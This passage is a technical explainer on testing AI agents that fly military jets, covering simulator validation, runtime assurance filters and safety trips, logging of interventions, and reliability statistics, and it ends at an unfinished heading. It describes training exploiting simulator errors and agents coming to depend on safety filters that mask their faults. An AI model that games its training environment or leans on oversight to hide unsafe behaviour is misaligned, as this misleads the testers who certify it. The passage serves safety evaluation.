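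Teams should set some flights aside to validate the simulator. If engineers adjust it until it matches ten flights, the match mainly shows that they adjusted it well. Correctly predicting ten new flights in advance would be much stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate. The team should then state the operating envelope in which the simulator matched the flights. Accurate predictions for turns of up to 6 g at 15,000 feet do not justify trusting the simulator for 8 g turns at 5,000 feet.

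### How simulator error changes the safety margin

In the imagined F-16 gunfight, the agent must stay at least 500 feet from the other jet. The team flies six test points in which the agent overtakes its opponent from behind and compares the closest distances with those from the simulator. All the figures are invented.

| Test point | Simulated minimum (feet) | Flown minimum (feet) | Simulated minus flown (feet) |
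|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 770 | 50 |
| 2 | 760 | 730 | 30 |
| 3 | 900 | 830 | 70 |
| 4 | 680 | 630 | 50 |
| 5 | 840 | 750 | 90 |
| 6 | 790 | 720 | 70 |

The real jets came closer than the simulated ones every time, by an average of 60 feet. One possible cause is a delay of 0.3 seconds that the model leaves out, since a jet closing at 200 feet per second covers 60 feet in that time.

The errors also vary, with a standard deviation of 21 feet. To allow for this, the team can calculate a prediction limit, which should cover 95% of new engagements of the same kind if the errors follow a bell curve. With only six comparisons, the limit adds 2.18 standard deviations, or 46 feet. As in the earlier example, each jet's recorded position may also be wrong by 25 feet, which adds another 50. The minimum distance the team should require in simulation is therefore:

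$$D_{\text{sim}} = 500 + 60 + 46 + 50 = 656 \text{ feet}$$

Correcting the limit can reverse a result. Suppose that in 10,000 simulated fights the agent never came closer than 540 feet, but came closer than 656 feet in 30 of them. It would have no breaches under the original limit but 30 possible breaches under the corrected one. That is 3 in 1,000, when the team's plan allowed fewer than 1 in 1,000.

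The team could retrain the agent to keep farther away, or add the missing delay to the simulator. If new flights confirmed that adding the delay removed the 60-foot error and the scatter stayed the same, the requirement would fall to 596 feet.

One new engagement in 20 could have a larger error than the 656-foot figure allows for, so a claim about very rare breaches needs a bigger allowance and more flights. The figure also applies only at similar closing speeds. At 400 feet per second, the aircraft would close 120 feet during the same delay instead of 60.

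### Sampling scenarios and searching for failures

Even a fast simulator cannot run every possible fight. Varying eight conditions, such as height, speed and starting angle, across ten values each would make 100 million combinations. The simplest approach is to draw scenarios at random, in the proportions the team expects in service. This gives a fair estimate of how often the agent will fail, as long as the expected proportions are right, but the sample will include few unusual fights. If 5% of fights start head on, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 50.

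A team can instead divide the envelope into groups and run a fixed number of fights in each, then weight the results by how common each group is. It might simulate 500 head-on starts but count them as 5% of the overall score.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied one condition at a time, with 144 simulated engagements at each setting. Their agent intercepted 83.3% of targets when it started behind them, 47.2% when it approached at 45 degrees, and 57.6% head on. Testing only the two extremes would have missed the worst angle. Varying one condition at a time can still miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine, such as a strong wind and a camera that loses the target.

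A deliberate search for failures uses each result to choose the next scenario. The team defines a margin m(x) for each scenario x, such as the closest distance minus 500 feet, and a search program looks for the scenario with the smallest margin:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; m(x)$$

If moving the opponent's starting position 300 feet to the left cuts the margin from 200 feet to 120, the program may try moving it farther. This usually finds failures much faster than random sampling, but it cannot show how common they are. Forty breaches in 1,000 searched fights do not mean that the agent breaks the rule 4% of the time, because the program selects fights that are more likely to produce breaches. Engineers need to throw out impossible scenarios, such as an opponent that turns at 20 g. They can then use the worst realistic cases to choose flight test points, starting with a virtual opponent.

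Training is also a search, and it can find mistakes in the simulator as easily as it finds good tactics. For a policy π, the score in simulation is the score it would get in reality plus an error e:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Training favours policies that score highly in simulation, whether the score comes from skill or from errors in the simulator. Even if those errors average zero over all policies, the policy with the highest score will tend to be one whose score is too high. For example, a simulator might model too little drag in very tight turns. A human pilot would rarely hold such a turn for long, but an agent could learn to spend most of the fight in one. A real jet flown that way would lose speed and become an easy target.

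The usual defence is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulated physics from run to run so that a trick that depends on one exact value stops working. Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied their aircraft's properties by up to 30%, which they acknowledge reduces performance somewhat. Randomization helps only with errors in the properties that engineers think to vary. Their frame-of-reference mistake remained because every randomized version of the aircraft shared it.

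That mistake happened to be fairly safe, because the agent learned to fly a simulated aircraft that was clumsier than the real one. A mistake that made turning too easy could have been much worse. A team can look for such errors by running the agent in a second simulator built from different data, and by checking how much of its flying is in conditions where nobody has compared the simulator with a real aircraft.

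### The Have Remy missile-evasion tests

Have Remy is probably the most relevant public example of this process on a full-size jet, because it was mainly meant to test whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to flight. During 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin to train agents to dodge missiles, then flew the agents on the X-62A.

According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin produced dozens of agents and tested them in simplified, randomised scenarios. The best moved on to medium- and then high-fidelity simulators. Finally, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the simulation campaign included billions of missions and that shaping the agents' training took hours.

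At least five agents then controlled the jet during about six flights in the autumn of 2025. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the agent control. A run ended when the agent dodged the simulated missile, the missile hit, or the jet exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight. If five agents shared them equally, each flew about 20.

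The team judged transfer partly by watching the jet. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said it mostly did what the crew expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. The company also had monitoring algorithms that compared the agents' behaviour in flight with their behaviour in simulation. The participants who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the method worked, and Lockheed Martin called the transfer "robust". But neither account includes the size of the differences or the size that would have counted as a failure, so outsiders cannot calculate a safety margin like the one above.

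Numbers are needed to judge how well an agent's behaviour transfers from simulation to flight, because a manoeuvre that feels strange to the crew may still match the simulator's prediction. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled an agent that banked right and pushed in order to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. This was good transfer if the simulator had predicted it and a failure if the simulator had predicted an ordinary left turn, but it is unclear from the published accounts which it had predicted.

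Lockheed Martin also says its engineers could recreate the flown behaviour in simulation and send corrected software to the jet within hours. This is very useful for finding faults, but reproducing a flight afterwards is easier than predicting it. The Aviationist points out that it is unclear whether the team retrained the software between flights. If it did, the 100 test points may cover more versions of the software than the number of agents suggests.

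The tests left out much of what makes missile evasion difficult. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) says the AI "detected" a surface-to-air missile, but it also says the warning was simulated, so the flights did not show that the agent could find a real missile with real sensors. The accounts describe only manoeuvres, although pilots also use flares, chaff and jamming to defeat missiles. They mention no other aircraft that the agent had to avoid and no check against the training rules.

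Nobody has published a survival rate either. The participants said the aim was not to dodge every missile, and some scenarios were impossible to survive. That was reasonable for a study of transfer, but it makes Have Remy weak evidence of effectiveness. For judging whether the agent follows rules, the most useful missing number is how many runs ended because it exceeded a safety limit.

Lockheed Martin's later X-62A intercepts used live sensor data, and DARPA's AIR programme uses real sensors, but neither would show that the missile-evasion agents can cope with a real warning sensor.

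### An open example

The interception study by van Hamersveld and colleagues is much smaller, but it includes details that military programmes rarely release, such as flight paths, closest distances, onboard videos and the team's mistakes. The interceptor is a 2.9-kilogram propeller-driven model aircraft that chases other drones. Its agent receives estimates of the target's position from a camera and directly controls the throttle and control surfaces. In simulation, getting within 3 metres of the target counted as an interception.

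The team made the flights harder in steps. At first, software on the drone drew an imaginary target into the camera data, which let the team test the agent's flying separately from its vision. After that, the agent chased a real drone whose pilot tried to avoid it.

| Target in flight | Interceptions | How the team judged success |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 5 of 6 | Video of the drone passing through the target |
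| Virtual, moving | 4 of 8 | Calculated distance of 3 metres or less |
| Real, manoeuvring | 3 of 6 | Pilots took over to prevent a collision |

The 50% success rate against moving targets in flight falls within the simulated range of 47.2% to 83.3% for different approach angles, and the paper describes performance in flight and simulation as comparable. But the flights mixed several angles, and the virtual targets used in flight never disappeared from the camera data, whereas those in simulation did. None of the simulated rates was therefore measured under the same conditions as the flights. Simulating each flown engagement from its recorded start would have given a better comparison.

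The real-target result is harder to interpret. The target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch, so the team estimated distances from video images. The estimates for the three successes were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, all outside the 3-metre limit used in simulation. The true distances may have been smaller, because in two cases the interceptor flew underneath the target after the image was captured. The pilots were also steering to avoid a crash. Calling these attempts successful is a reasonable human judgment, but the simulation measured success differently. Fighter testers will have the same problem whenever a safety pilot ends a run early, so they should decide beforehand how to score such runs.

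In one of the failures, the vision software locked on to a bird or another aircraft, the operators mistook it for the target, and the agent chased it. The simulator used for training had included missed detections but no false ones, so no number of additional runs would have revealed how the agent would respond to a false detection.

The simulator also ended every engagement at interception. In flight, the agent passed through the virtual target and then turned sharply to find it again. That hardly matters for a drone designed to explode when it reaches its target. In a mock dogfight, however, two jets may be very close together just after a simulated kill, and an agent whose training always stopped there would have no practice at separating safely.

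## Keeping the flight safe without hiding the agent's faults

An agent that has done well in simulation may still do something dangerous in the air, so test teams add safeguards that restrict or correct its commands, or take control of the aircraft from it. These safeguards make the flight much safer but the results harder to interpret, because a jet with a bad agent can stay within its limits if the safeguards keep correcting the agent's commands.

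### Layers of protection

The simplest layer is a command limiter, which replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted value. If the limit is 4 g and the agent commands 6 g, the limiter passes on a 4 g command to the aircraft.

Runtime assurance monitors the aircraft and changes or replaces the agent's commands before the aircraft breaks a limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three designs. A filtering system makes small changes to the agent's commands. A switching system flies a prepared safety manoeuvre, then gives control back. A latched system keeps control for longer, until the aircraft meets specified conditions. Filtering disturbs a test least, but its corrections are the easiest to overlook.

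F-16s already carry a system of this kind to protect human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the jet's path over the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li note that it contains no machine learning and that it acts later than a human pilot would, so that it rarely interferes with a mission. It therefore prevents crashes but not breaches of the training rules. For example, a jet at 3,000 feet is far below the 5,000-foot minimum for unrestricted dogfights, but the system may not act because it may not predict a crash.

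A safety trip disconnects the agent completely when the aircraft reaches a monitored limit. The final layer is a safety pilot, who can disconnect the agent for any reason, including a bad feeling.

The filter has to act before the other safety layers do. Hobbs and colleagues planned a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, in which a learned agent would join formation with a crewed jet, with a filter, safety trips and a safety pilot as protection. If the pilot takes over when the jets come within 700 feet of each other and the filter acts only at 600, the test will never show whether the filter works.

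The layers can also fail together. Hobbs and colleagues list the loss of GPS as a possible cause of several hazards, including collisions. If the agent and the filter use the same position data, one fault can cause errors in both. A safety pilot who can see the other jet has a separate source of information.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A's main protection is a system of safety trips that long predates its AI agents. The Air Current reports that engineers proved the trips in the late 1990s and that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, a safety pilot for the dogfight programme, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", then slowly improve.

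Because of that delay, the trips confine experiments to a smaller flight envelope than an ordinary F-16's, so the jet still has a safety margin when the pilot takes over. Tests within that smaller envelope don't establish that an agent can fly safely at the aircraft's limits.

Hobbs and colleagues give examples of what such a system may monitor, including airspeed, g, roll rate, the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the position and speed of the control surfaces. These all describe the jet's own motion, so limits on them could stop an agent from overstressing the aircraft but not from passing smoothly within 300 feet of an opponent. Officials said the trips in the dogfight campaign also guarded against unethical actions, so the team may have added other limits, but the published accounts do not list them.

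Immature software can fly because the safety argument rests mainly on the trips that disconnect the agent rather than on the agent itself. Kohler writes that machine learning was historically prohibited because of high risk and a lack of independent control, and the X-62A supplies that control. Developers can rewrite an agent overnight without changing the system that disconnects it. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this let the team update its agents and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness or safety issues. The laboratory and DARPA made 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022.

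Verifying each new agent by conventional methods would have taken far longer. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that these methods might need hundreds of billions of hours of testing to assure the safety of an autonomous control system.

### The XQ-58A, with no pilot on board

The XQ-58A Valkyrie cannot carry a safety pilot, so its testers divided the safeguards among the aircraft, the agent and people elsewhere. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the safeguards for the July 2023 flight. The aircraft's own computer clipped the agent's commands and disabled the agent if the jet exceeded its speed or altitude limits. Developers had trained the agent to stay within limits, and it was also supposed to disable itself if it exceeded them. A remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and had to do so if the aircraft passed any abort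 limit in the test plan. After the agent was disconnected, the aircraft levelled its wings and nose and held its speed before the remote pilot took control.

Bowers, from the 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, from MIT, looked for gaps in this arrangement with a method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). For each command that a person or computer can give, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or continue it for too long. Thomas gives the example of a drone that could crash even though every part of the system works as designed. The drone abandons a landing because it infers a strong crosswind, although it has too little fuel for another attempt. The operator, who has a report of acceptable wind on the ground, expects it to land and orders it down too late.

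For the Valkyrie, the analysts assumed that the agent might do anything at any time. They found three main weaknesses:

- The limiters checked commands one at a time, without considering combinations or what had come before. A fast roll and a hard pull might each be acceptable but overload a wing together. An agent could also roll left and right more and more violently while every command stayed in range.
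- Testers could not easily change the speed and altitude at which the aircraft disabled the agent. The only way to test the mechanism was to fly at the real limits, where a failure would be most dangerous.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control.

The air force's chief of AI test and operations said the July 2023 mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Bowers and Thomas called the framework effective but imperfect, and said the aircraft's own mechanisms would not prevent every likely problem. Because the design was already fixed, the team had to cover some gaps with test procedures, which the analysts called heavy-handed. Their assessment is more useful because it identifies particular gaps,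 and because one three-hour sortie was unlikely to exercise every layer.

### Why reviewers still rate the risk as high

Gray told The Air Current that every X-62A test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. But Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance* quotes Andrew van Timmeren of Anduril as saying that "airworthiness risk is assessed as high" for almost any uncrewed aircraft, and especially for the dogfight programme's demonstrations. This is an industry panellist's account, and the reviewers' own ratings do not appear to be public.

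Gray and Van Timmeren were probably answering different questions. Gray was describing a test point with all its protection in place: safety trips, a restricted envelope and a pilot on board. An airworthiness review assesses whether the evidence shows that the aircraft and its software meet accepted safety criteria. Van Timmeren expected the rating to stay high until somebody adapted the criteria or wrote new ones. Good protection does not solve that problem, because it reduces the harm an agent can do without showing how the agent will behave.

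Uncrewed aircraft also lack a pilot in the cockpit, the safeguard that makes Gray's rating easiest to accept. A remote pilot depends on a radio link and may see less than a pilot on board.

Runtime assurance may eventually help close the gap between the two ratings. Hobbs and Li consider it the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, since engineers cannot yet prove enough about how neural networks behave. Reviewers could concentrate on the smaller program that protects the aircraft. They would have to be sure that this program covers every dangerous action, and Bowers and Thomas found that the Valkyrie's limiters did not.

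### How Guardrails decides when to act

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a runtime assurance system that blends a pilot's or agent's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. The system starts with a constraint function, h, which is zero or more when the aircraft is within a limit and negative when it is outside. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's height minus the floor's height. When several limits apply, h is the smallest of the individual values, so it is negative if the aircraft is outside any of them.

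An aircraft can be unsafe even when h is positive. For example, a jet 1,300 feet above the floor may be diving too steeply to level out in time. Guardrails therefore predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. On the X-62A, that manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the jet away from a boundary.

The turn takes a lot of space. Its radius is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

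where V is speed, φ is the bank angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 700 feet per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 8,800 feet. A jet flying straight at a geofence (a boundary it may not cross) would have to start turning more than a mile and a half away.

Let x be the aircraft's present state, including its position, height and attitude, and let φ_b(θ, x) be its predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. Guardrails calculates

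$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big)\right\}$$

The first term is the smallest margin over the next T seconds. The second checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can safely continue in, such as having completed the turn. The implicit safe set contains all states for which h_I is zero or more. It is "implicit" because the computer works out whether the aircraft is in the set by predicting its path, rather than by using a boundary engineers have mapped in advance.

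Suppose the floor is at 18,700 feet and the diving jet is at 20,000 feet, so its present margin, h, is 1,300 feet. If the predicted path bottoms out at 19,000 feet and ends safely, h_I is 300 feet. In a steeper dive from the same height, the path might bottom out at 18,600 feet, making h_I −100 feet. The jet would then already be outside the safe set, although it is still 1,300 feet above the floor.

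The final step is to mix the commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{agent}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

Here u is the command sent to the aircraft. The blending value λ is close to 0 when the jet is well inside the safe set, which leaves the agent's command almost unchanged. λ rises to 1 at the edge, where only the backup command remains, and the constant β sets how sharply it rises. In the invented example below, β is 0.005 per foot, the agent commands 0 g, which would steepen the dive, and the backup command is 2 g.

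| Predicted margin, h_I (feet) | Blending value, λ | Command sent (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

An aircraft that starts inside the safe set is mathematically guaranteed to stay there, because at the edge it flies the backup manoeuvre alone, and the set contains only states from which that manoeuvre succeeds. But the guarantee applies to the model used for the predictions, which treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points where the jet is going.

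Many other filters search for the safe command closest to the one requested. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, developed one that avoids other aircraft as well as boundaries. They tested it only in simulation, and acknowledge that simple ways of adding limits on how hard an aircraft can turn or accelerate would lose the formal guarantee. Guardrails includes such limits because its backup manoeuvre uses only commands the aircraft can follow.

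### What the Guardrails flights showed

The team flew the 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot, not an AI agent, supplied the commands.

In one test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, commanding much more than the 4 g limit. In another, the pilot pushed the jet towards a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700. Guardrails kept it between them, and λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always had some control. To test the geofence, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it, and the pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll back towards it. The hardest tests combined the geofence, the floor and the g limit, and one lasted about ten minutes, with the pilot repeatedly trying to break through.

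The floor was an artificial limit thousands of feet above the ground, so breaking it would not have endangered the crew. The Valkyrie's testers could not set their fixed limits this way.

The paper reports a 100% success rate, but the measured load exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the commanded g, and the real aircraft briefly overshot it, which the simplified model did not predict. The paper suggests removing these overshoots with a larger margin or a better model. A tester should still record them as breaches, because an agent's developers might otherwise come to assume that "no violations" allows small ones.

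The jet also bobbed up and down near the floor as λ rose and fell, and Guardrails began acting relatively far from the floor. Stronger intervention near the floor would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. Guardrails did not control speed, and in some tests the jet slowed rapidly. Guardrails also did not protect against collisions with other aircraft, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

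The flights are good evidence that this kind of filter can work on a fighter against a determined human, but weaker evidence that it would work against an AI agent. A person who feels the aircraft resist will usually adjust, while an agent trained without the filter has never had its commands changed and might respond strangely. An agent can also reverse its commands many times a second, which could make the bobbing worse. An obvious next step is to repeat the tests with an agent trained to try to exceed the limits.

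Something similar may have started. According to the U.S. Air Force, the HAVE HOLIDAYS campaign on the X-62A in April 2026 included a third-party agent and "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by users. The Air Force did not say in its announcement whether the rules used Guardrails, whether the agent flew under the rules, or how often they intervened.

### How little time a pilot has

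In the X-62A's closest reported nose-to-nose passes, the jets were 2,000 feet apart at what was probably a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. The time left before they would be 500 feet apart was

$$t = \frac{2{,}000-500}{1{,}760} \approx 0.85\text{ seconds}$$

Suppose a safety pilot needs 0.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the disconnect switch, and the jet needs another 0.4 seconds to start turning. By then, the jets would be about 416 feet apart, and the agent would already have broken the 500-foot rule. An automatic system that reacts in 0.05 seconds would start the turn while the jets were still about 1,200 feet apart.

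Even that would be too late on a true collision course. A jet turning at 5 g takes about 2.5 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, and in that time the two jets get about 4,400 feet closer. If the other jet keeps flying straight, the automatic system would have to act when the jets were about 5,200 feet apart, and the pilot when they were about 6,000 feet apart.

Once the jets are within 2,000 feet of each other, safety depends mostly on their paths already being clear of each other. Collision protection has to predict how close they will pass, as Guardrails does for a floor or a fence, because waiting until they are close leaves no time to act. For the same reason, a tester can't assume that a pilot who didn't disconnect the agent in the last second was satisfied with its flying. The pilot may have had no time to disconnect it.

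### Finding out what kept the aircraft safe

Two agents can have identical safety records for very different reasons, as in this invented comparison:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 50 | 50 |
| Breaches of the 500-foot rule | 0 | 0 |
| Engagements in which runtime assurance changed a command | 1 | 19 |
| Automatic trips | 0 | 4 |
| Pilot takeovers for safety | 0 | 2 |

A report that gave only the breaches would make the agents look equally good. To tell them apart, a team needs four separate logs on the same clock:

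- Raw commands: what the agent asked for, before anything changed it.
- Altered commands: what the aircraft received, and which layer made the change.
- Automatic trips: the time, the limit involved and the aircraft's state.
- Pilot takeovers: the time and the pilot's reason. Pilots also take over at the end of a normal test point, so a bare count is misleading. One of the Guardrails tests ended with a takeover, which did not make it a failure.

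Officials said that pilots never had to disconnect the agent in the X-62A dogfights, but this covers only part of the last item. A safety trip disconnects the agent without any action by the pilot, and a filter can correct the agent without disconnecting it, so the statement could be true no matter how many automatic interventions occurred.

When logging interventions, the team must decide in advance how large a change counts as one, because with Guardrails λ is never exactly zero and every command changes slightly. A high λ may also change a command very little, since the agent may already be commanding the same turn as the backup manoeuvre. The team should therefore record the difference between the raw and altered commands. It should also group altered commands into events, because a two-second correction at 50 commands a second alters a hundred commands but is only one intervention.

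Hobbs and colleagues count losing the recorded data as a hazard, because the crew would have to fly the test again and take the same risks. They also list "soft" constraints that no system enforces, such as staying out of another jet's wake. Breaches of these constraints won't appear in a log of interventions, so the team has to look for them separately.

Logs record when the protection acted, but not what would have happened without it. Testers can estimate that, as accurately as the simulator allows, by restarting a simulation from the moment of each intervention with the protection off. If the agent then passes 800 feet from its opponent, the intervention was unnecessary, but if it passes at 200 feet, the protection prevented a breach.

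Testers can also set an automatic safety system to record when it would have taken over, without letting it act. On the Have Raider flights, which Hobbs and colleagues date to 2015, the automatic system for avoiding other aircraft worked this way, and the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision. This method shows how the agent flies without automatic corrections, but it removes a layer of protection, so it is safest when the opponent is virtual.

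The team should also test the filter without the agent. The Have Leash plan would do this with a scripted program, which can deliberately break a limit the same way every time. If the filter fails, the team doesn't have to work out whether the agent did something unusual.

### Agents that come to rely on protection

Protection can change what an agent learns as well as its test results. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents on simulated tasks, some with runtime assurance and some without, then tested them with the protection on and off. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, one group trained with protection learned to depend on it, succeeding 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off.

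Not all agents came to depend on the protection. Agents trained to balance a pendulum did equally well with it on or off. In three-dimensional docking, a group that lost reward whenever the protection intervened succeeded 89% of the time with it on and 92% with it off. Even in the groups where dependence appeared, only some agents became dependent, apparently depending on the random numbers used in training. A test team therefore cannot infer from the training method that a particular agent is independent, and has to test each one with the protection off, normally in simulation.

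These tasks are much simpler than air combat, so we can't infer much about fighters from the percentages. But the problem seems to occur in more than one study. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), protection intervened on 80.6% of the steps in one version of a pendulum task, so any safety in that version would be mostly due to the protection rather than the controller.

The team should report how safe the agent and its protections are together, because a commander uses the whole system. But the agent's own faults still matter, because the protections used in testing may not all stay in place. An uncrewed jet will have no safety pilot on board, and the X-62A's safety trips are specific to that aircraft.

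How often the agent needs help also matters when the protection is permanent. If the protection works independently of the agent's mistakes, then

$$P(\text{breach}) = P(\text{agent needs help}) \times P(\text{protection fails when needed})$$

Suppose the protection fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. An agent that needs it in 1 of every 10 engagements will cause a breach about once in 10,000 engagements. For an agent that needs it in 1 of every 1,000, the rate falls to about once in a million. The risk will be higher than these figures if a single fault can give both the agent and its protection wrong information.

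Interventions can also make a good agent look bad. If a filter acts too early, it may turn the jet away just before a valid shot that would have broken no rule. The team should mark such engagements in the effectiveness results, or the developer may spend months correcting the agent when the fault is in the filter.

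## Working out how much evidence reliability needs

In the invented comparison of Agents A and B, each agent flew 50 engagements without breaking the 500-foot rule. An agent that broke the rule in 1 of every 20 engagements on average would still complete 50 without a breach about 8% of the time. The strength of a clean record as evidence depends on the number of trials, what the team counts as a trial, and whether one result helps to predict the next.

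### Deciding what to count

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) expresses reliability as a probability. A team that does the same has to define a trial, a condition and a failure before it starts counting.

A trial is one opportunity to fail. For an AI pilot, it could be a single command, an engagement or a whole flight. An agent that sends 50 commands a second sends 15,000 in a five-minute fight. If none is faulty, a tester who counted each command as a trial could claim a failure rate below 1 in 5,000. But an agent with that rate would still send an average of about three faulty commands per fight. The commands are also closely related, because each responds to nearly the same situation as the one before.

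In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) address the same problem in self-driving cars. They count each decision by a car's safety monitor as a trial, not each camera or radar reading, and acknowledge that these decisions are only approximately independent. In mock dogfights, it is usually best to count each engagement as a trial, since the jets return to set starting positions before the next one.

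A condition is the set of circumstances in which a trial takes place, such as the starting position, the opponent, the weather and the software version. Salako and Muhammad's example log records the type of road, the weather, the car's speed and the version number, so that an assessor can count only the decisions that match the claim.

The team should also sort failures by type:

| Type | Example | What it is evidence about |
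|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A sensor loses power | The aircraft's equipment |
| Software crash | The agent's program freezes and repeats one command for three seconds | The agent's program and computer |
| Poor decision | The agent turns away from an easy shot | Mission effectiveness |
| Rule violation | The agent passes 450 feet from the other jet | Conduct |

Suppose 100 engagements include four hardware faults, one crash, ten poor decisions and no rule violations. A total of 15 failures would not help anyone decide what to do, because a mechanic can fix a hardware fault by replacing a part in one jet, but a software fault is present in every jet that carries the same version.

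Salako and Muhammad found that records without enough detail about failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not rule out that all four were missed dangers.

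A hardware fault can also cause a rule violation, for example if a faulty sensor makes the opponent seem 1,000 feet farther away than it is. The team should log the fault and the violation as one event, just as it should for a manoeuvre that breaks two rules.

The team also needs a rule for runs that end early. A run is not a valid trial if the safety pilot stops it because of cloud, but it counts as a failure if the pilot stops it because the agent is flying dangerously. Somebody outside the development team should make these decisions, because a developer could otherwise improve the agent's record by classifying failures as invalid runs.

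### Repeating one condition or trying many

A team with 50 engagements to fly has to divide them between measuring repeatability (consistency under the same conditions) and robustness across different conditions.

If testers fly all 50 runs from one starting position, they will learn a lot about that position only. Flying once from each of 50 positions covers the envelope much better, but testers may not notice that the agent fails half the time from one of them, because a single run there has an even chance of going well. Flying five times from each of ten positions is a reasonable compromise. An agent that fails half the time from one of those positions would get through all five runs there only about 3% of the time.

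If the simulator and the agent contain no randomness, 1,000 runs from an identical start will produce the same fight 1,000 times, so the team should count them as one trial.

### What a clean record can support

Let p be the probability that the agent fails in one trial. The probability that it succeeds is 1 − p, and the probability that it succeeds in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find an upper bound on the failure rate, the team looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

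$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than p_U, the team would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so testers call p_U a 95% upper bound. A technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gives the same equation for a series of pass-or-fail tests with no failures.

When there is one failure, the team has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

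$$(1-p_U)^n + n\,p_U(1-p_U)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

| Independent trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 19.3% |
| 21 | 0 | 13.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% |
| 100 | 1 | About 4.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

These figures come from the formula alone and are not estimates for any programme. The Guardrails team flew 14 test points and the X-62A dogfight team made 21 flights, but neither set of flights meets the formula's conditions, so 19.3% and 13.3% can't be used to judge how often those systems fail. The bound is also not the most likely failure rate. An agent that completes 100 trials without a failure might fail only once in 100,000, but 100 trials are too few to show it.

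For the imagined F-16 gunfight, the test plan allowed no more than one software failure in 100 engagements. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. At five minutes per fight, that is about 25 hours of testing on the real flight computer on the ground, which is quite feasible. A programme that accepted 80% confidence would need only 161 trials.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 is much harder to demonstrate. The Have Remy missile-evasion tests completed about 17 test points per flight, and at that rate 2,995 trials would take about 176 flights. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,740. The plan therefore applied the 1 in 1,000 limit on breaches of the 500-foot rule to simulation. In flight, it required only that no breaches occur, and 50 engagements without a breach would support a claim that the breach rate is no more than about 5.8%.

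Developers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that demonstrating very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They argue that strong evidence gathered before road testing could substantially reduce the distance.

### Why real flights do not fit the formula

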